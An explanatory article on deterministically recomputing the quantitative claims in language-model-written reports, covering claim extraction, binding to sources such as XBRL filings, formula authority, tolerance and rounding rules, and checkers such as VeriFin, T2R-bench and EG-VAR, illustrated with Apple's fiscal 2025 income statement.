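# Deterministic recomputation of quantitative claims in language model outputs

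## What does it mean to recompute a language model's numbers?

Deterministic recomputation checks the figures in text written by a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text by predicting each piece from what came before. People now use LLMs to draft company analyses, news copy and scientific papers. A separate, ordinary program takes a figure from the text, looks up the data the figure should be based on, recalculates the figure by a fixed rule and reports whether the two values agree. The idea is older than language models. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, lists among its forerunners the GRIM test of 2017, which catches reported averages that no sample of the stated size could produce.

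### Three sentences about Apple

The annual report that Apple files with the US securities regulator makes a convenient example. Apple's *2025 Form 10-K* (2025) lists these amounts, in millions of dollars, for the fiscal years that ended in September 2025 and September 2024:

| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales (revenue) | 416,161 | 391,035 |
| Cost of sales | 220,960 | 210,352 |
| Research and development | 34,550 | 31,370 |
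| Selling, general and administrative | 27,601 | 26,097 |
| Total operating expenses | 62,151 | 57,467 |

Suppose a model sums up the year like this: "Revenue rose 6.4% to $416.2 billion. Operating expenses were $62.2 billion. Costs are well under control."

The $416.2 billion in the revenue sentence can be looked up, but the 6.4% has to be calculated. Dividing the increase of $25,126 million by the earlier revenue of $391,035 million gives 6.43%, so the sentence is correct after rounding.

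Checking the operating-expenses sentence takes a sum, 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151. Apple prints that total, so a checker could look it up instead, but it can't rely on every total being printed. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026), a paper on a checker for figures drawn from company filings, uses the same income statement as a test question and removes the total, so the answer has to come from the two lines above it.

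The claim "Costs are well under control" has no agreed calculation. Operating expenses grew 8% while sales grew 6%, which suggests that costs are not under control. But operating expenses were 15% of sales in both years, which suggests that they are, although to one more decimal place the share rose slightly, from 14.7% to 14.9%. Operating expenses and cost of sales together rose 5.7%, more slowly than sales. An analyst could defend any of these measures, and nothing in the claim's wording indicates which to use, so whether it passes depends on which one the checker's author picks.

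### The parts of a check

A *quantitative claim* is a statement that asserts a number, a change, a ranking or a comparison of amounts, such as "Operating expenses were $62.2 billion." One sentence can contain several claims, so a checker starts with *claim extraction*, splitting a report into statements that a program can test one at a time.

Each claim needs a *source of record*, the data, filing, log or code output that the claim is checked against. For Apple, that could be the printed 10-K or its version in XBRL, the machine-readable format companies use to tag figures in their official filings. The source must be independent of the text being checked. The trading system in *Vibe-Trading* (2026) checks its answers before release and excludes as a source any file that the model wrote or edited, because such a file would only confirm the model's own output.

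*Binding* links the claim to the exact entry it describes, identified by entity, measure, period and unit. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a World Bank protocol (Solatorio, 2025), stores every reference value as a record with an indicator, an entity, a time, a value and a unit. The Apple claim binds to Apple Inc., total operating expenses, fiscal 2025, in millions of dollars. A claim that "operating expenses were $57.5 billion in 2025" would be wrong even though the filing contains that figure, because the figure is for 2024. Reporting a real number from the source for the wrong experiment, measure, period or entity is a *misattribution*.

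What remains is arithmetic. *Recomputation* means working out the claimed value again from the bound entries by a fixed formula or program. The *tolerance* is the largest difference between the stated and the computed value that still counts as agreement. With *v* for the stated value, *f* for the formula, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the entries and τ for the tolerance, the claim agrees with its source when

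|*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) − *v*| ≤ τ.

For the operating expenses, the difference is |62,151 − 62,200| = 49 million dollars. The sentence passes with a tolerance of 50 million dollars, which is half a unit in the last decimal place of "$62.2 billion". It would fail with a tolerance of half a million dollars, though few readers would call it wrong.

A checker can find that a claim agrees with the source, find that it disagrees, or abstain. Hall and colleagues label these results Verified, Violated and Abstain. A checker abstains when it cannot establish the facts or the formula, so *abstention* does not mean that the claim is false. It should abstain on "Costs are well under control" because the sentence has low *specificity*, meaning that it is imprecise; "6.4%" is more specific than "grew strongly". *Coverage* is the share of a report's claims that the checker marks Verified or Violated. A *false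 accept* is a wrong claim that passes, and a *false alarm* is a correct claim or document that the checker flags as wrong. A good checker also records each number's *provenance*, the data and calculation that produced it, so that mistakes can be traced.

### What "deterministic" promises

A check is deterministic when the same claim, data and formula always give the same verdict. Anyone who runs the subtraction above with the same tolerance will get 49 million and find that the claim passes.

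Recomputation is deterministic only once its inputs are fixed. In *VeriFin*, a language model reads the question and proposes which measure, period and formula to use, and Hall and colleagues describe the verdict as deterministic only after the facts and the calculation are fixed. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) distinguishes computational verification, which establishes that an output meets a stated specification given certain inputs, from semantic verification, which would establish that the output is true of the world. Koomullil does not attempt semantic verification.

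A deterministic checker can misread a claim, and it will misread it the same way every time. If the program used Apple's product sales as "revenue", which went from 294,866 to 307,003, it would compute a rise of 4.1% and wrongly flag a correct claim of 6.4%. Hall and colleagues report that their program rejected a correct answer about fiscal 2025 because it had compared the answer with facts from fiscal 2026.

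Agreement with a source also doesn't show that the source is correct. If Apple's filing contains an error, a sentence that repeats the error will pass the check. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) define "verified" as consistent with the official documents they selected, and state that it does not mean objectively or permanently true. Companies amend their reports, so a claim that agreed with last year's version may disagree with this year's.

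A number can also match its source exactly and still be the wrong one to emphasize. "Net income rose 19.5%" would pass recomputation, since Apple earned $112,010 million, up from $93,736 million the year before. But income before tax rose only 7.5%. Most of the gap comes from a lower tax bill, which Apple attributes largely to a $10.7 billion drop in the provision tied to the State Aid Decision, a European ruling on its taxes. A reader who took 19.5% as the growth of the business would overestimate it.

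### Why a model with the right data can print a wrong figure

A language model can miscopy a number from a filing in its input because it generates the digits, whereas a spreadsheet copies a cell by its address. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) explains why generating them is less safe. Training lowers the average error per token (the fragment of text that the model produces at each step), but it does not guarantee that a long copy will be exact. In ordinary prose, grammar and meaning help the model recover from a wrong word, but a wrong digit is as plausible as the right one. If each token has a small chance ε of error, the chance of copying *T* tokens without error is roughly (1 − ε)^*T*. At one error in a thousand, a run of a thousand tokens is error-free only 37% of the time.

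Haque and colleagues asked eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to copy lists of long decimals into computer code. With 100 numbers, about 41% of the runs were perfect, and one model made no errors. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs was perfect. These rates do not apply to ordinary reports, because the task is much harder than writing a report with fifty short figures and some of the long outputs may have hit a length limit.

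Stronger models have the weakness too. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro copy strings made up of two symbols and lists of synthetic measurements. On longer inputs, the share of exact copies often fell well below half. They propose that a model finds its place in the original by matching the surrounding text and does not reliably track position, so a repeated pattern can send it to the wrong spot. They made the strings repetitive on purpose, which makes this a stress test. Financial tables are also repetitive, with similar labels in neighboring rows and years side by side, and Luo and colleagues found agents that swapped two adjacent rows even though they had the official filings. The same mechanism might cause such swaps, but neither group tested this.

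Besides copying numbers correctly, a model has to choose the right operands and formulas. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) gave complete files to three commercial chat systems in April and May 2026. One answer gave a company's revenue as $2,949 million, but the 10-K lists $2,977 million. Another should have divided operating cash flow of $945 million by deferred revenue of $1.76 billion, but it used a different revenue line of $16 billion, which made the ratio about nine times too small. A third used the formula in the request but added 4% annual growth that nobody had specified.

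Retrieval, which fetches relevant documents and places them in the model's input, does not solve this problem. It improves access to the right number but, as Haque and colleagues point out, does not change the writing step. Citations do not solve the problem either. The model generates the figure and the reference separately, and Solatorio notes that it may name the right dataset beside the wrong value, for instance 6% for Philippine economic growth in 2024 when the World Bank published 5.7%. Readers tend to assume that a cited number matches its source, so the citation can make the error harder to notice.

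### Fixed rules or a second model

The main alternative is an *LLM judge*, a language model asked to decide whether a claim is supported. People who prefer fixed rules object that a judge can fail in the same way as the writer. Hall and colleagues argue that a plausible explanation may conceal a wrong operand, period, unit or calculation, and that a judge may approve it. Fluent wording doesn't affect a program that recomputes the figure. When their program rejects a claim, it identifies the inconsistent filed value, formula or stated amount, so a person can check it. *Beyond fabrication* adds that a learned verifier "would itself require verification".

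People who build both kinds of grader have described the drawbacks of code-based ones. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes code-based graders as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug, but also as brittle to valid variations and lacking in nuance. In one test about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better, and failed the test as written. A figure checker can have smaller problems of the same kind. For example, a rule that expects "operating expenses" may have no entry for "overheads", a term a judge would understand. *Vibe-Trading* says its checks cover only the numerical forms and reference rules it supports, and do not guarantee that every unit label or financial interpretation is correct. A judge might also mention the tax charge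 behind Apple's 19.5%, which subtraction cannot identify.

Model-based graders can be nearly as repeatable as fixed rules on average. Anthropic lists non-determinism among the weaknesses of such graders, but when Shaik and colleagues had three models vote on each point of an answer and graded the same answers three times, overall accuracy varied by less than 0.2 percentage points. Individual verdicts can still change between runs even when the average is steady, and the study did not compare the panel with human graders. Repeatable results can also be wrong, whether they come from a panel of models or from a fixed rule with a bad binding.

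Once the entries behind a claim like "$62.2 billion" have been identified, the case for checking it by addition is strong. Anthropic recommends an exact match for questions such as a company's third-quarter revenue, and would use a model for less exact tasks, such as finding gaps and unsupported statements. The main dispute is over how to determine what the sentence refers to before doing the arithmetic. *VeriFin* uses a language model for this step, tests the proposed plan against the filing and a list of documented definitions, and abstains when neither the question nor these sources supply a complete formula.

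## How does a checker turn a sentence into a calculation?

A checker can confirm "Operating expenses were $62.2 billion" by adding 34,550 and 27,601. First, it has to find the claim in the report, convert the figure to the filing's units, identify the type of calculation needed, locate the right entries and choose a formula. Most of the mistakes that researchers have traced in these systems come from these earlier steps rather than the arithmetic.

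### Extracting, normalizing and classifying the claim

The simplest way to find quantitative claims is to search for digits. *T2R-bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reports that language models write from industrial tables, splits each report into sentences and uses text-search patterns to pick out those that contain an integer or a decimal. This method would find the operating-expenses sentence. It would also pick up "Apple filed its 10-K", which contains a number but no amount to check, and it would miss "Research spending exceeded administrative costs", a comparison that a program could easily test. A language model can find claims written without digits, but then the procedure relies on a model from the first step.

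Next the checker normalizes the figure, putting it in a standard form for comparison. "$62.2 billion" becomes 62,200 million US dollars, with a note that the writer rounded to the nearest 100 million. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains (extended preprint)*, describe a checker for reports on damaged medical devices that does this for dates and serial numbers. It accepts 03.11.2024 as the same date as 2024-11-03, but flags the identifier BF-1HTJO because the source has BF-1HTJ0, ending in a zero instead of the letter O. A program that scored the two identifiers by similarity might treat them as the same, so the system compares dates, identifiers and numbers exactly and uses similarity scores only for free text. Normalization rules depend on assumptions, however. The date rule works only if the day comes first, and an American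 reader would take 03.11.2024 to mean March 11.

In its evaluation, the system caught just over 83% of the invented dates, identifiers and similar items, and 72% of the invented free-text statements. An exact comparison always detects a difference between two strings, so the system probably missed items in the first group because it failed to find them or to match them with the right part of the source.

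The checker then classifies the claim, which determines the kind of calculation it needs. The five common types all occur in ordinary statements about Apple's year:

| Type | Claim | Calculation (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Revenue was $416.2 billion | read one entry: 416,161 |
| Change | Revenue rose 6.4% | (416,161 − 391,035) / 391,035 |
| Sum | Operating expenses were $62.2 billion | 34,550 + 27,601 |
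| Ratio | Operating expenses were 14.9% of revenue | 62,151 / 416,161 |
| Ranking | Research and development was the larger operating expense | 34,550 > 27,601 |

The type depends on the source as well as on the wording, since a sum becomes a lookup when the source prints the total.

### Binding the claim and finding an authority for the formula

The operating-expenses sentence names neither the company nor the year. A reader gets both from the title and surrounding text, and a checker has to do the same before it can bind the claim. VeriFin, the checker by Hall and colleagues, avoids this difficulty because it starts from a question, such as "What were Apple's FY2025 total operating expenses?", and a model's numerical answer. To use it on a report, a person or another program would first have to turn each sentence into such a question.

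VeriFin first retrieves passages only from the company's filing, so that it cannot retrieve another company's table. The planner, a language model, uses these passages to propose the measure, period and formula. VeriFin then searches the company's XBRL facts for each entry in the plan. Every figure in these facts has a period, a unit and a standard tag such as AccountsPayableCurrent.

VeriFin tries up to three ways to match the planner's words to a tag. If the company has declared which lines make up the requested subtotal, VeriFin takes the tag from that declaration. Otherwise it checks a registry of 126 financial concepts. If that fails too, it looks for tags whose labels contain every word in the table row's label and picks the one with the fewest extra words.

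The entry must also match in period and unit. For the Apple question, this leaves 34,550 and 27,601 and rules out the 2024 amounts of 31,370 and 26,097. When VeriFin finds an entry through the registry, it uses the filed value instead of the number the planner read in the passage, which removes copying errors here. But the program then no longer detects values that look wrong for their tags. If the formula needs NetIncomeLoss and the program binds ProfitLoss, a similar measure that includes profit belonging to outside shareholders, the mistake appears only later, as a contradiction that can make a correct answer look wrong.

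The formula needs a source as well. VeriFin accepts one from four places, in this order:

1. an operation stated in the question itself;
2. the filing's calculation linkbase, the part of an XBRL filing in which the company declares which lines add up to which totals;
3. a registry of 59 financial metrics, which Hall and colleagues compiled from teaching materials for financial analysts, accounting taxonomies and the definitions in benchmark questions;
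4. a definition in the text of the filing.

If none of these gives a complete and unambiguous formula, VeriFin abstains. A company's own declaration takes precedence over a textbook, so if a company counts restructuring charges as operating expenses, VeriFin does too.

For Apple, the linkbase is enough to specify the calculation. A declared total has the form *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, where each weight *w* is +1 or −1. For operating expenses, both weights are positive, which gives 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151. For gross profit, cost of sales has a negative weight, which gives 416,161 − 220,960 = 195,201.

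### Why the formula must come before the answer

VeriFin's planner chooses the facts and the formula from the question and the filing, without using the number under test. A checker that searched for a calculation to fit the number would pass some wrong claims. For example, if a model wrote that Apple's operating expenses were $34.6 billion, the checker would find that research and development alone matches. If the model wrote $283.1 billion, the checker would find that operating expenses plus cost of sales matches. An income statement with a dozen lines and three years of data has many sums and differences that could match a wrong number.

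A language model may make the same mistake without being told to look for a fit. In *VeryTrace*, a paper on checking step-by-step reasoning, Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) warn that a model translating a solution into formal code may leave out a condition that the solution violates, which makes the solution appear valid. Their system therefore extracts the conditions from the problem alone before translating the solution. Compared with doing both at once, this raised accuracy from 88% to 95% on 150 robot-planning tasks and from 26 to 27 correct answers on 30 competition mathematics problems, but lowered it from 71% to 69% on puzzles about family relationships. These results support hiding the answer less strongly than the Apple example does, because the samples are small and the experiment measured the accuracy of the final answers, not how many wrong ones got past the checker.

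A claim and its number appear in the same sentence of a report, so a checker has to separate them deliberately. It could blank out the figure ("Operating expenses were ___ in fiscal 2025") before a model plans the calculation, and restore it only for the comparison.

### Executing the calculation and returning a verdict

VeriFin passes the bound values, the formula and the answer to Z3, an SMT solver. Such a solver determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. With *m*ᵢ for the filed value of entry *i*, *c* for the computed value, *v* for the stated value and τ for the tolerance, the conditions are

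(*x*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ for every entry *i*) and (*c* = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)) and (|*c* − *v*| ≤ τ).

For Apple, the conditions become *x*₁ = 34,550, *x*₂ = 27,601, *c* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and |*c* − *v*| ≤ 0.5, where *v* is the model's answer and all values are in millions of dollars. If the model answered 62,151, the conditions are compatible and the verdict is Verified. If it answered 57,467, the total for 2024, the conditions contradict each other and the verdict is Violated. VeriFin also abstains if Z3 cannot determine whether the conditions are compatible.

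VeriFin takes its tolerance of half a million dollars from the precision of the filing, which is too strict for a rounded figure like "$62.2 billion". The whole procedure for the sentence looks like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Extraction | one claim: operating expenses, $62.2 billion |
| Normalization | 62,200 million US dollars, rounded to the nearest 100 million |
| Classification | sum |
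| Binding | Apple Inc., fiscal 2025: research and development, 34,550; selling, general and administrative, 27,601 |
| Formula | the two entries added, as the company declares |
| Execution | 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151, a difference of 49 |
| Verdict | Verified if τ is 50 million; Violated if τ is 0.5 million |

This sum doesn't require a solver, and a calculator would give the same result. Z3 is useful here because it can list the conflicting conditions and show whether the stated number is too high or too low. Each entry also includes the filing's accession number and the tagged fact's identifier, so a person can look up the fact.

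The explanation may also help the model correct its mistake. When Hall and colleagues asked Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, to revise its rejected answers without details, it corrected 6.5% of them. With the solver's diagnosis, it corrected 46.3% on the first attempt. The two figures come from different sets of questions, so this is not a controlled comparison. The diagnosis can also include the filed values and the arithmetic relation, which leaves the model much less to work out.

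### How VeriFin performed

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on three sets of questions. They built the largest, XBRLFiling, which has 600 questions about 15 measures from the annual reports of 28 US companies. They took another 67 questions from FinanceBench and 403 from TAT-DQA, two older benchmarks for financial questions. Six language models answered the questions, and VeriFin checked the answers. It accepted no answer that the researchers could identify as wrong, for any model on any set.

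An LLM judge accepted 166 correct and 87 wrong answers from Qwen3-30B on the 600 XBRLFiling questions, while VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones. The judge could not have matched VeriFin simply by rejecting more answers, because it already accepted fewer correct ones. But the judge had only the question, the retrieved passages and the answer, while VeriFin also had the tagged facts and the declared formulas. Part of VeriFin's advantage comes from this better data, and the test doesn't show how a judge would perform with the same material.

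VeriFin's own mistakes are false rejections, meaning correct answers that it marks as Violated. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B and for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six models:

| Answering model | Question set | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | XBRLFiling (600) | 304 | 0 | 63 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B | FinanceBench (67) | 24 | 0 | 8 | 15 |
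| Qwen3-30B | TAT-DQA (403) | 196 | 0 | 73 | 82 |
| GPT-5.5 | XBRLFiling (600) | 560 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | FinanceBench (67) | 34 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | TAT-DQA (403) | 282 | 0 | 28 | 80 |

Depending on which of the six models answered, VeriFin rejected 37 to 73 correct answers on XBRLFiling, 6 to 12 on FinanceBench and 28 to 73 on TAT-DQA. It abstained 0 to 16 times on XBRLFiling, 12 to 34 times on FinanceBench and 80 to 152 times on TAT-DQA. VeriFin sometimes abstained because the answering model had produced no usable number, and sometimes because it could not connect values in the filing to the concept in the question. Hall and colleagues trace some of the false rejections to wrong periods, inconsistent plus and minus signs and misread measures. In one case, the program mistook the net value of property and equipment for the gross value and then wrongly adjusted for depreciation.

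False rejections become a bigger problem as the writing model improves. GPT-5.5 answered 597 of the 600 XBRLFiling questions correctly. VeriFin caught all three errors but also rejected 37 correct answers, so only about one in thirteen of its rejections identified a real mistake. The judge did about as well. It accepted one wrong answer, and its reported accuracy implies that it rejected roughly 43 correct ones.

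The false rejections also raise doubts about whether VeriFin checked each question the same way every time. VeriFin reached a verdict on 108 correct XBRLFiling answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and rejected 73 of them. GPT-5.5 also answered nearly all of those 108 questions correctly. If the verdict depended only on the question and the correct value, VeriFin should have rejected GPT-5.5's answers to most of the same 73 questions, but it rejected only 37 of GPT-5.5's correct answers in total. Perhaps the planner produced different plans in different runs, or the researchers counted some rounded answers as correct that fell outside VeriFin's tolerance. Hall and colleagues mention disagreements between the two standards, but do not say how many.

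A more basic reason to be careful with the XBRLFiling result is that Hall and colleagues built the questions from the calculation relationships that companies declare in their filings, and VeriFin can read its formulas from the same declarations. The answer key and the checker therefore add up the same entries in the same way, so a wrong answer has almost no chance of passing when VeriFin binds the entries correctly. The 600 questions are a fair test of binding, but they provide little evidence about whether VeriFin can find the right formula when nobody has declared it.

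FinanceBench has a similar overlap, since 19 of the 59 metrics in VeriFin's registry are specific to that benchmark. For two of the models, VeriFin accepted only ten answers whose correctness was known. None of them were wrong, but with so few answers, the true share of correct answers could be as low as 69% at the 95% confidence level. TAT-DQA is the most informative of the three sets, although Hall and colleagues kept only questions they could match to a filing with usable XBRL data. VeriFin accepted no wrong answers there, but it abstained on 20% to 38% of the questions.

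### Writing a new program for each claim

VeriFin needs tagged data and an authoritative source for the formula, and most tables come with neither. The alternative is to have a language model write a new program for each claim. T2R-bench, by Zhang and colleagues, does this for reports based on 457 tables from industry and government. It extracts the sentences with numbers, and a model turns each claim into a question whose expected answer is the stated number. Three code-writing models then each write a program to answer the question. If at least two agree, T2R-bench compares their result with the report. If no two agree, or if too many programs fail to run, it discards the claim.

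Lin and Tang (2026), in *MM-ReportBench*, adapt this method to reports that contain charts as well as text, with 386 writing tasks based on 185 tables. Their three models write queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from tables, and a claim passes if at least two of the three agree within 1%. For Apple's operating expenses, a suitable query would be:

`SELECT SUM(amount) FROM income_statement WHERE year = 2025 AND item IN ('Research and development', 'Selling, general and administrative')`

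The calculation returns 62,151. The stated 62,200 is well within 1% of that, but 62,700 is also within 1%, and most readers would consider it wrong.

This approach works on almost any table, without a registry or XBRL. The reports in both studies scored low. In T2R-bench, DeepSeek-R1, the model with the best overall score, got 75 out of 100 for numerical accuracy on single tables but only 28 on tables with more than 50,000 cells. Some of that drop occurred because Zhang and colleagues cut off tables that were too long for a model's input, so the model writing the report had not seen all the data. Lin and Tang also read 200 reports by hand and found invented or wrong numbers in 38.5% of them.

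The two benchmarks score claims differently when the programs disagree. Zhang and colleagues discard claims that the programs cannot settle, which removes difficult claims from the result. Lin and Tang report the share of all numerical claims that pass, so a true claim counts against the report if the three programs disagree about it.

Agreement between programs protects against slips, but it does not supply an independent formula. Suppose each of three models misreads a claim 10% of the time. If the misreadings are independent, two or more will misread the same claim only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), and they might still get different numbers. If the misreadings come from the wording of the claim, all three may make the same one, which would keep the rate near 10%. For example, three models might all take "costs" in "Costs rose 5%" to mean cost of sales, which did rise 5%, when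 the writer meant operating expenses, which rose 8%. Their unanimous result would then confirm a wrong claim. A company's declared formula can also be wrong or unsuitable, but it doesn't come from the models doing the checking.

The stated number may also influence the programs. In MM-ReportBench, the model that generates the questions receives the whole report and returns the stated value, the question and an SQL query in a single response. It therefore has access to the answer that would confirm the claim when it writes the question, which VeriFin's design avoids.

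Both papers compare their scores with human ratings. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.908, but they calculated it for five models and a set of human-written reports, using overall scores that combine numerical accuracy with coverage and writing quality. A high correlation on such averages shows that the benchmark ranks writers sensibly, but not how often its verdict on a single number is right.

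### Translation errors

In both approaches, a language model usually reads the sentence and translates it into a form a program can execute. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) measures how often that translation goes wrong. Ren's system, EG-VAR, answers questions about tables and checks its answers with Lean 4, a program that verifies formal proofs line by line. One language model translates the question into a formal statement. Another looks up cells and computes totals with ordinary software tools, then proposes an answer and a proof. Lean accepts the proof only if each input traces back to a recorded use of a tool and each step follows from the ones before. If no proof succeeds, the system abstains.

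A conference abstract on the same system, *EG-VAR* (2026), divides answers that are "verified but wrong" into three categories:

- An **attestation gap** occurs when an input does not come from the source. A model might fill in Apple's research spending from memory and then add it correctly.
- A **deduction gap** occurs when the inputs are real but the conclusion does not follow from them. Ren altered a table to give Egypt a population of 12 and asked whether Egypt or Yemen had more people. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, looked up 12 for Egypt and 25,252,000 for Yemen, and answered "Egypt" in all three runs.
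- A **formalizer mistake** occurs when the inputs and the reasoning are sound but the formal statement does not match the question. A checker that read "operating expenses" as "cost of sales" would make this mistake.

Lean's rules close the first two gaps. On 120 questions with formal statements prepared in advance, EG-VAR answered all 120 correctly, while the same model with the same tools but no proof requirement answered 114 correctly. Lean cannot detect a formalizer's mistake, because it checks only whether the proof is valid for the formal statement. It also relies on reviewed rules about what each table means, such as that the "name" column identifies a crater. If such a rule is wrong, Lean will accept wrong answers.

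When Sonnet translated the same 120 questions itself, Ren counted four clear translation errors (3.3%), and Lean accepted all four answers. Asked for the average market value of the top five oil and gas companies, Sonnet dropped "top five" and averaged all the ones in the table, which gave 241.6 instead of 276.06. It used league goals where the question said total goals, and got a difference of 6 instead of 7. It left out the country when asked about mountains in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It also chose the wrong matching rule for a column that combined months with years, so it counted 9 hurricanes in September instead of 19.

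The rate was 1.7% (two of 120 questions) for Opus, a stronger Anthropic model. An appendix describes the Opus test as a rerun of the nine questions on which Sonnet had made a translation error or given up. If the 1.7% comes from that rerun, it is accurate only if Opus would have made no mistakes on the other 111.

Both rates may be higher in ordinary reports. Ren selected these questions because they were unambiguous, yet five of Sonnet's approved answers differed from the reference because the model used another defensible reading. Ren counts those separately, along with two cases where the benchmark was wrong. Altogether, 11 of the 112 answers that Lean approved differed from the reference. Even at 3.3%, a report with 50 claims would have about an 80% chance of at least one misreading, if the errors were independent.

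A checker compares its result with a number that someone else wrote, so misreading a claim will usually produce a mismatch. EG-VAR answers questions and has no stated number to compare with, so a mistranslated question leads to a wrong answer. If a report correctly gives 276.06 as the average for the top five companies and the checker computes 241.6 because it missed "top five", the result is a false alarm. This fits VeriFin's record of many false rejections and no known false accepts. The danger is that the writer and the checker misread the data in the same way. If both miss "top five", the report will state 241.6 and the checker will confirm it. This is more likely when the same model does both jobs.

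Some translation errors are easy to catch mechanically. In the Congo example, the model's notes listed a country filter that was missing from the formal statement, and a simple program could catch this by comparing the two. Ren has also built, but not yet evaluated, a version in which three models translate each question separately and have to agree. As with the SQL queries, this should remove some random errors, but it will not help where the wording misleads all three models.

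## How close must a stated number be to the computed one?

Writers round numbers, so a checker's result will rarely match the stated number exactly, even when the checker has parsed the claim correctly. The checker therefore needs a rule for setting the tolerance.

### Half a unit in the last digit

The usual rule accepts a stated number that lies within half a unit of the computed one, counted in the last digit stated. Hall and colleagues, for example, allow 0.05 percentage points for a percentage with one decimal. A number *v* with *d* decimal places then stands for the range

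[*v* − 0.5 × 10^(−*d*), *v* + 0.5 × 10^(−*d*)].

"6.4%" covers 6.35% to 6.45%, which includes Apple's revenue growth of 6.43%. The number of decimal places, *d*, is negative for numbers rounded to tens or hundreds. For example, "$62.2 billion" is 62,200 in millions, rounded to the nearest hundred, so *d* = −2 and the range is 62,150 to 62,250.

Companies declare the rounding precision, *d*, of figures they tag in XBRL, but prose usually doesn't state it. "$400 billion" could mean 350 to 450 billion or 399.5 to 400.5 billion. Assuming the wider range risks accepting wrong figures, while assuming the narrower one risks flagging correct ones, so a checker might look at how other figures in the report are rounded.

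The rule also assumes that the writer rounded to the nearest value, but some writers truncate, dropping the extra digits. *Calculations 1.1* (2022), a draft standard from XBRL International, defines ranges for both methods. For example, $62,151 million rounds to "$62.2 billion" but truncates to "$62.1 billion". A checker set to truncation would reject the correctly rounded figure because it accepts "$62.2 billion" only for values from $62,200 million up to $62,300 million.

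### When the inputs are rounded too

Suppose the only source is a press release that gives Apple's revenue as $416 billion and $391 billion. The exact revenues then lie between 415.5 and 416.5 billion and between 390.5 and 391.5 billion. Growth is new revenue divided by old revenue, minus one, so it is lowest when the new figure is as small as possible and the old one as large as possible:

- lowest: 415.5 / 391.5 − 1 = 6.13%
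- highest: 416.5 / 390.5 − 1 = 6.66%

Interval arithmetic carries the whole range of each input through the calculation. *Towards Puffin* (Gray, De Angelis and Ferson, 2021), a paper on software that adds uncertainty calculations to existing programs, gives the rules for the four basic operations. Division works only if the denominator's range excludes zero.

Rounding can make a correct sum look wrong. Rounded to the nearest billion, Apple spent $35 billion on research and development and $28 billion on selling, general and administrative costs. These add up to $63 billion, but the actual total of $62.151 billion rounds to $62 billion. The first figure could stand for anything from $34.5 to $35.5 billion and the second for anything from $27.5 to $28.5 billion, so their sum could be anywhere from $62 to $64 billion. This overlaps the range that rounds to $62 billion, which is $61.5 to $62.5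 billion, so the three rounded figures are compatible.

XBRL International uses this overlap test, which removes many false alarms. *Calculations 1.1* (Ramanan, 2024) compares it with the older test, which ignores rounding, on 3,080 European company reports for 2022. The overlap test flagged 2,696 sums, 85% fewer than the 17,585 flagged by the older test. Ramanan attributes most of the drop to rounding. The comparison counts flags, not confirmed mistakes, so it doesn't show how many small errors the wider ranges let through. XBRL International warns that false alarms still occur when a report omits some of the lines in a sum.

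Overlapping ranges show only that a claim could be right. With revenues rounded to 416 and 391 billion, every one-decimal growth rate from 6.1% to 6.7% passes, although only 6.4% is correct. When a program tests whether two uncertain numbers are equal, Gray and colleagues treat overlapping ranges as "I don't know". A checker with rounded inputs should first look for exact ones. If it finds none, it can still reject "7.5%", whose range lies outside the possible growth rates of 6.13% to 6.66%, and verify "more than 6%", which is true across that range. For "6.4%", it should abstain or report that the claim is compatible with the source.

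The range of acceptable answers also depends on how the program writes the formula. Research and development made up 55.6% of Apple's operating expenses. Suppose the program has only rounded figures, 35 for research and 28 for administrative expenses. If it divides the range for research by the range for the total, it gets 53.9% to 57.3%. That range is too wide because research is also part of the total, and it can't be low in one and high in the other. Rewriting the share as 1 / (1 + administrative / research) uses each input once and narrows the range to 54.8% to 56.3%, which is enough to reject a wrong claim of "54%" that the first version would accept.

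Rounding also makes errors harder for language models to catch. Panda (2026) reports in *FinVerBench* that one model caught every planted error in unrounded financial statements but only 79% in rounded ones.

### Four ways to match

A checker may need different rules for different numbers. Solatorio defines four matching modes for Proof-Carrying Numbers, the World Bank protocol. With *v* for the stated value and *x* for the value in the source:

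- Exact matching requires *v* = *x*.
- Rounded matching requires round(*v*, *d*) = round(*x*, *d*), where *d* is the number of decimals that the policy sets.
- Alias matching requires *v* × *s* = *x* for an approved scale *s*, so "5K" matches 5,000.
- Tolerance matching requires |*v* − *x*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|*x*|) and an approved qualifier such as "about" in the text. Here δ is a fixed amount and ρ a share of the source value.

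Exact matching suits identifiers and counts but can be too strict for measurements. In Solatorio's sample program, a model gave Philippine growth as 5.69%, and the program flagged the figure because the database held 5.69201612823412.

With rounding to whole numbers, however, "6%" counts as a match for 5.7%, although Solatorio elsewhere calls this mismatch a hallucination. Whether "6%" is an error therefore depends on the mode.

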